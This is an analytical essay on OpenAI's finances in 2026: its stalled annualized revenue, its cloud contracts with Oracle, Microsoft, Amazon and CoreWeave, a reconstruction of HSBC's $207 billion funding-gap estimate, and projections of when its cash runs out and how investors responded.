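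Since then, growth has stalled. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which extrapolates a short recent period to a full year, stood at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported from The Wall Street Journal. That was the same level as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. (An apparent drop from $70 billion in October was something else. Investors had added sales through cloud partners to make the figure comparable with that of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, explained.)

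OpenAI could still reach its forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, which implies first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and a total of $22.4 billion for the first nine months. A full fourth quarter at the November rate would add $12.5 billion and bring the year's total to $34.9 billion.

The 2027 forecast of $105 billion in revenue is much harder to meet. If OpenAI starts the year at an annual rate of $50 billion and grows in a straight line, it has to reach a rate of $160 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 박, so it could miss the forecast by a wide margin and still pay its bills in 2027.

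### The supplier contracts

OpenAI's four largest published cloud commitments add up to about $710 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the Oracle contract was worth $300 billion over about five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, with no published schedule. 鲍 and 张 reported that its agreement with Amazon now covers $138 billion over eight years. CoreWeave, which rents out servers with Nvidia's chips, announced three contracts in 2025 worth up to $22.4 billion in total.

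This sum is close to the $750 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute through 2030, according to the Journal in July. According to 박's summary, the Journal in December described about the same amount as commitments. But the contracts don't end in 2030. The last column shows how much OpenAI would pay from 2026 to 2030 if it paid each contract in equal yearly amounts.

| Supplier | Total, $ billion | Period | Due 2026–2030, $ billion |
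|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 300 | about five years from 2027 | 240 |
| Microsoft | 250 | unpublished | 0 to 250 |
| Amazon | 138 | eight years from 2026 | 86 |
| CoreWeave | up to 22 | mostly before 2031 | 22 |
| Sum | 710 | | 350 to 600 |

By this estimate, the four contracts cover 40% to 70% of the $856 billion in the July presentation. The lower half of the range is more realistic, since payments usually start small while suppliers are still building. The remaining $260 billion to $510 billion would have to come from smaller contracts, OpenAI's own sites and chips, and purchases it has not yet agreed to. OpenAI can still decide against those purchases, so the forecast is less fixed than the headline commitments suggest.

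OpenAI's $250 billion contract with Microsoft is the largest unknown. At the 2025 rate of $17.2 billion a year, OpenAI would need more than 14 years to spend that amount. To finish by 2030, it would have to spend at about three times that rate.

The contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave are probably the firmest. Both companies report a backlog, the revenue they have yet to earn from signed contracts. 鲍 and 张 put it at $638 billion for Oracle and about $104 billion for CoreWeave at the end of June 2026. These totals cover all customers, and OpenAI's $300 billion would be nearly half of Oracle's.

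OpenAI has contracted for 6 gigawatts of data center capacity from Oracle, but most of it is still under development, and delays would push both the servers and the payments to later years. The chip maker Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's Jalapeno chip in its 2027 fiscal year but has warned that the actual date will depend on land, power and buildings.

Investors can't easily look up how much a supplier depends on OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors found that the thresholds for disclosing a customer or a deal apply to a single year or a single transaction. A customer that will pay hundreds of billions of dollars from 2028 may therefore fall below the threshold in 2026. About $75 billion of Oracle's backlog involves customers who pay in advance or bring their own chips. If OpenAI is one of them, it bears part of the financing burden itself and burns cash earlier than a rental contract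 would suggest.

Some agreements have already changed. Amazon's began at $38 billion in November 2025 and grew by $100 billion three months later. Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but this became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Because the Nvidia agreement was a source of funding, its reduction left OpenAI with $70 billion more to find elsewhere.

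Amazon is also both a supplier and an investor. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, equal to almost three years of payments under OpenAI's cloud contract with Amazon if spread evenly. The investment helps OpenAI pay for the servers but does not reduce its cash burn, because it is funding rather than revenue.

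## What outside analysts concluded about whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI needs money from investors such as Amazon to cover the costs that its revenue from customers doesn't. In November 2025, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated that it would need another $207 billion from investors by 2030. That estimate is out of date because OpenAI has since raised $122 billion and increased its spending forecasts, but the method still works with newer figures.

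### How HSBC arrived at $207 billion

*OpenAI won’t make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that an HSBC team led by Nicolas Cote-Colisson started from OpenAI's contracts to redo an October forecast. OpenAI had since signed its cloud deal with Microsoft and its first one with Amazon without raising new capital. The two deals brought its planned capacity to 36 gigawatts. HSBC estimated that cloud services and AI infrastructure would cost OpenAI $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030.

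That sum probably pays for much less than 36 gigawatts. Lichtenberg wrote that OpenAI was aiming for the full capacity by the end of the decade, but the technology news site Techzine reported that HSBC expected only a third of it, about 12 gigawatts, by then. Altman's figures are more consistent with the lower number. He priced 30 gigawatts at $1.4 trillion, and at that rate 36 gigawatts would cost about $1.7 trillion.

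Techzine calls the $620 billion data center rent an annual figure, but Lichtenberg does not. The rent couldn't be that high every year before 2030 if OpenAI's infrastructure costs for the whole period are $792 billion. If the figure is annual, it would have to be for a later year, with all 36 gigawatts running.

HSBC projected that OpenAI's revenue would reach just over $213 billion in 2030. It assumed that OpenAI would grow from 800 million users to about three billion by then, or 44% of the world's adults outside China, and that the share who pay would rise from 5% to 10%. It also included income from advertising and AI agents. HSBC found a large funding gap even though its revenue forecast was higher than OpenAI's own, which was about $200 billion at the time.

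The last step compares OpenAI's cash flow with the money it already had or could expect. The press accounts of this step are hard to follow. Techzine and ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* both describe $282 billion of cumulative free cash flow as money OpenAI could use to pay its bills. Adding the other sources of funds gives about $350 billion, which is more than $440 billion short of the $792 billion in costs. If the $282 billion is a cash burn instead, the shortfall is close to the reported figure of more than $200 billion, and Lichtenberg says HSBC expected cumulative free cash flow to be negative. The table shows that reading, in billions of dollars.

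| Item in HSBC's model, to 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cumulative free cash flow, read as a burn | −282 |
| Investment by Nvidia and sale of shares in the chip maker AMD | +26 |
| Unused debt and equity facilities | +24 |
| Cash available | +17.5 |
| Sum | −214.5 |

The sum falls between $207 billion and $217 billion. Techzine gives the higher figure, which includes a $10 billion safety buffer, while ITdaily counts the buffer within the $207 billion. This reading leaves a few billion dollars unexplained, but no other reading comes close to the reported figures.

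HSBC's projected burn of $282 billion was about four times what OpenAI was telling investors. OpenAI's September 2025 forecast implied a net burn of $69 billion for 2026 to 2030. The two revenue forecasts for 2030 were almost the same, so the disagreement was mainly about compute. OpenAI expected to spend about $550 billion on servers, data centers and chips, about $240 billion less than HSBC projected, which is more than enough to explain the $213 billion difference in burn.

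### Which assumptions matter most

HSBC's model assumes that 10% of users pay. If 20% did, OpenAI would take in another $194 billion, almost enough to close the funding gap. Another 500 million users would add only $36 billion. The result therefore depends far more on the share of users who pay than on the total number of users. That works against OpenAI, which in 2025 was much better at attracting users than at getting them to pay.

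The $194 billion is revenue, and OpenAI would keep only part of it. People tend to use the product more once they start paying, which raises the cost of serving them. But OpenAI already pays to serve them as free users, so the extra cost should be well below the average cost of serving a subscriber.

Compute spending matters at least as much. Cutting the $792 billion by 26% would close the gap by itself, provided that the cut didn't reduce OpenAI's revenue. HSBC's analysts wrote that "one unknown parameter is the flexibility that OpenAI may have" to adjust its commitments to demand or to its finances, as quoted in PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*.

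### HSBC's forecast a year later

OpenAI's compute projections have moved closer to HSBC's. Its July 2026 presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion and cash burn at $278 billion, within 2% of HSBC's $282 billion estimate. The periods differ by a few months and some of the agreement is luck, but HSBC, working from public contracts, came closer to OpenAI's later numbers than OpenAI's own forecast did at the time.

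OpenAI's revenue has so far grown faster than it needs to reach HSBC's figure of $213 billion in 2030. Getting there from $13 billion in 2025 takes growth of about 75% a year, which at a steady pace would put 2026 revenue at $23 billion. OpenAI is heading for about $35 billion. From there, it would need to grow 57% a year to reach HSBC's figure and 78% a year to reach its own forecast of $350 billion. Businesses now bring in more than half of revenue, so the growth has also come from a different source than HSBC emphasized.

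Repeating HSBC's calculation with OpenAI's July figures gives a smaller gap. Reports of OpenAI's cash at the end of 2025 range from just under $25 billion to about $40 billion. With the $122 billion raised in March 2026 and the $11 billion that investors put into the current round in November, OpenAI has covered between $158 billion and $173 billion of the $278 billion. It would still have to raise $105 billion to $120 billion.

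This is a favorable case because it assumes OpenAI will meet its revenue forecast. If 2030 revenue were instead the $213 billion HSBC forecasts and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $137 billion more in that year alone, and the gap would be roughly $250 billion. Lower usage would reduce costs and offset some of that increase. OpenAI's funding need could also peak above the five-year total. In its February forecast, OpenAI expected to generate $39 billion of cash in 2030, after four years of burn. If the July forecast follows a similar pattern, OpenAI will need nearly $40 billion more by the end of 2029 than the total.

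### How long the cash lasts

According to a prediction that circulated in early 2026, OpenAI would run out of money by mid-2027. This was reasonable given the forecasts known at the time, assuming no new investment. OpenAI expected to burn $17 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2027. At that rate, it would have run out in March 2027 if it started 2026 with $25 billion in cash, or in August 2027 if it started with $40 billion.

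The prediction's estimate of OpenAI's cash burn was too low. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, and at that rate the cash it held at the start of the year would not have lasted until December. The prediction has still almost certainly failed, because investors put in more money. In a single round, they committed about three times as much as OpenAI had in the bank.

EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the $122 billion as "investor commitments", so some of it could still have been outstanding months later. OpenAI's cash balance gives a rough check. The company held more than $130 billion at the end of September, after burning perhaps $25 billion to $31 billion in nine months. If it started the year with $25 billion to $40 billion, it must have received somewhere between $115 billion and $136 billion from investors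 and lenders. Most of the money committed in March has therefore probably arrived, unless OpenAI borrowed heavily.

The next table carries the balance forward, in billions of dollars. It spreads the burn for the last three quarters of 2026 evenly and assumes OpenAI has received the $11 billion from the current round.

| | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | | 130 |
| Burn, fourth quarter of 2026 | −14 | 116 |
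| Current round, first part | +11 | 127 |
| Burn in 2027, December forecast | −40 | 87 |

In December, Forlini cited a source familiar with OpenAI's finances who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which fits the table. The Information reported that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, so the fourth-quarter cash burn may be above $14 billion. A difference of a few billion dollars wouldn't change the year the money runs out.

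The February forecast put OpenAI's cash burn for 2028 at $85 billion, which would leave the company with about $2 billion at the end of that year. But the July total implies that the net burn for 2028 to 2030 has roughly doubled since February. If the increase is spread evenly over the three years, the 2028 burn rises to about $117 billion, and OpenAI runs out of cash that autumn.

If revenue in 2027 instead stayed at the current annual rate of $50 billion, less than half of the forecast, and OpenAI spent everything it has planned, it would burn about $95 billion. It would start 2028 with around $32 billion, enough for a few months, so even in this rather extreme case it wouldn't run out of money by mid-2027. But OpenAI needs new money or a smaller plan well before 2028, because a company can't wait until its last dollar to raise more, and suppliers planning a data center for 2029 will want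 to know who will pay for it.

### What investors and lenders have done

In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. In September it set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says the first $11 billion came in early November. In December OpenAI was still looking for the rest.

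The missing $9 billion would cover less than three months of the cash burn forecast for 2027, but it matters more as a sign of whether OpenAI can raise the next $100 billion. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest, and that closing the round had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. Between ChatGPT's release and this round, OpenAI had usually raised more than it asked for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

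Some of the reluctance is about price. OpenAI was asking for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% above the $850 billion valuation from March, at a time when AI shares were falling and shares in its rival Anthropic had just become available on the stock market. Investors who refuse the higher valuation may still accept the March one. To raise $105 billion to $120 billion, OpenAI would then have to sell 12% to 14% of itself instead of 8% to 10%. Existing shareholders would dislike the extra dilution, but it wouldn't ruin them.

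Investors also had complaints that would be harder to fix with a lower price. They told the Financial Times that they were frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed and worried by how fast it was burning cash. Annualized revenue is one example of the limited disclosure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the figure combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products. OpenAI declined to comment when Forlini asked how it calculated the figure.

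A stock market listing would force OpenAI to publish its accounts and give it access to a much larger pool of money. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *OpenAI披露年化收入僅500億美元 低於早前預期*. Stan relayed a target valuation of $1 trillion that month. OpenAI has since pushed the listing to the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly, as Dina reported. If it did, buyers in the current round would start with a loss, so they have good reason to wait.

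Borrowing is the other way to fill the gap, and OpenAI plans to do it, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its loans expensive. HSBC had already called debt "possibly the most challenging avenue" in November 2025, because Oracle and Meta had borrowed so much for AI that investors were becoming nervous.

OpenAI's partners have done most of the borrowing so far. In November 2025, a Financial Times analysis published by The Irish Times put the total at almost $100 billion. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or build for it. The investment group Blue Owl and builders such as Crusoe depended on OpenAI's payments to service another $28 billion, and the debt package for Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin made up most of the rest. The Financial Times concluded that OpenAI was benefiting from the debt without taking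 on the financial risk. That is true of the loans, but OpenAI still owes the rent that is supposed to repay them. Part of OpenAI's equity funding also comes from SoftBank's borrowing, so SoftBank would have less to invest in the next round if it ran short of credit.

Investors' confidence in these arrangements changed quickly. In September 2025, Oracle's shares rose 40% in one day on the revenue it expected from OpenAI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Can the debt fueling the new wave of AI infrastructure buildouts* (2025). Two months later, HSBC noted a sharp increase in the price of insurance against an Oracle default. Investors were now pricing in the risk that Oracle would struggle to cover the cost of fulfilling its OpenAI contract.

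### OpenAI's replies

Altman has usually answered such doubts briefly. After announcing the $1.4 trillion plan in October 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was "comfortable with this" because he expected revenue and the models' capabilities to grow. He replied "Enough" when a podcast host asked him how the company would pay.

OpenAI's more detailed defense begins with the claim that demand exceeds its capacity. The delayed products and expensive short-notice purchases of 2025 support this, but recent months fit it less well. Landymore reported that insiders blamed the stalled revenue of October and November on customers not increasing their spending and on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. More servers wouldn't help with customers who prefer a competitor's model. At the start of December, The Information also reported on unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which suggests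 that computing power in general was becoming less scarce. However, two months is a short time, and a better model could bring the shortage back.

OpenAI also argues that compute produces revenue, and its best example is the third quarter of 2026. According to 信報財經新聞, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue grew 77% during the quarter and that annualized revenue from its business products grew 107%. Quarterly costs rose by only about 25%. But revenue then stopped growing while spending continued to accelerate. OpenAI could answer that training pays off only when the next model comes out. This is plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to test over any period shorter than a year or two. Even over longer periods, a correlation between compute and revenue wouldn't show which causes the other, since a company with more customers has to buy more servers anyway.

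When reporters asked about the stalled revenue, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that cybersecurity offered new opportunities, and that the company was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. Advertising brings in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion. OpenAI needs $70 billion of additional revenue in 2027 to meet its forecast, so advertising would have to grow many times over to supply a third of that.

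The most important reply to concerns about the funding gap is that OpenAI can adjust its spending to match its sales. If it can, OpenAI controls the size of the gap and would shrink it by spending less when investors lose interest. The contracts partly support this, since the four largest cover only an estimated 40% to 70% of the compute planned through 2030. HSBC thought OpenAI might also negotiate its way out of some leases, because "less capacity is always better than a liquidity crisis". Landlords with debts to repay might well accept lower rent if the alternative were OpenAI's insolvency.

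OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests the opposite. Revenue is on course to beat the February forecast by about $5 billion and cash burn to exceed it by $20 billion. OpenAI is therefore on course to spend about $25 billion more than planned, with the extra revenue covering only a fifth of the increase. But it had plenty of cash from the March round and little reason to hold back, so 2026 is a poor test of what it would do under pressure. A better test will come in the first half of 2027, when OpenAI has to decide how much capacity to order for later years while it prepares to go public.
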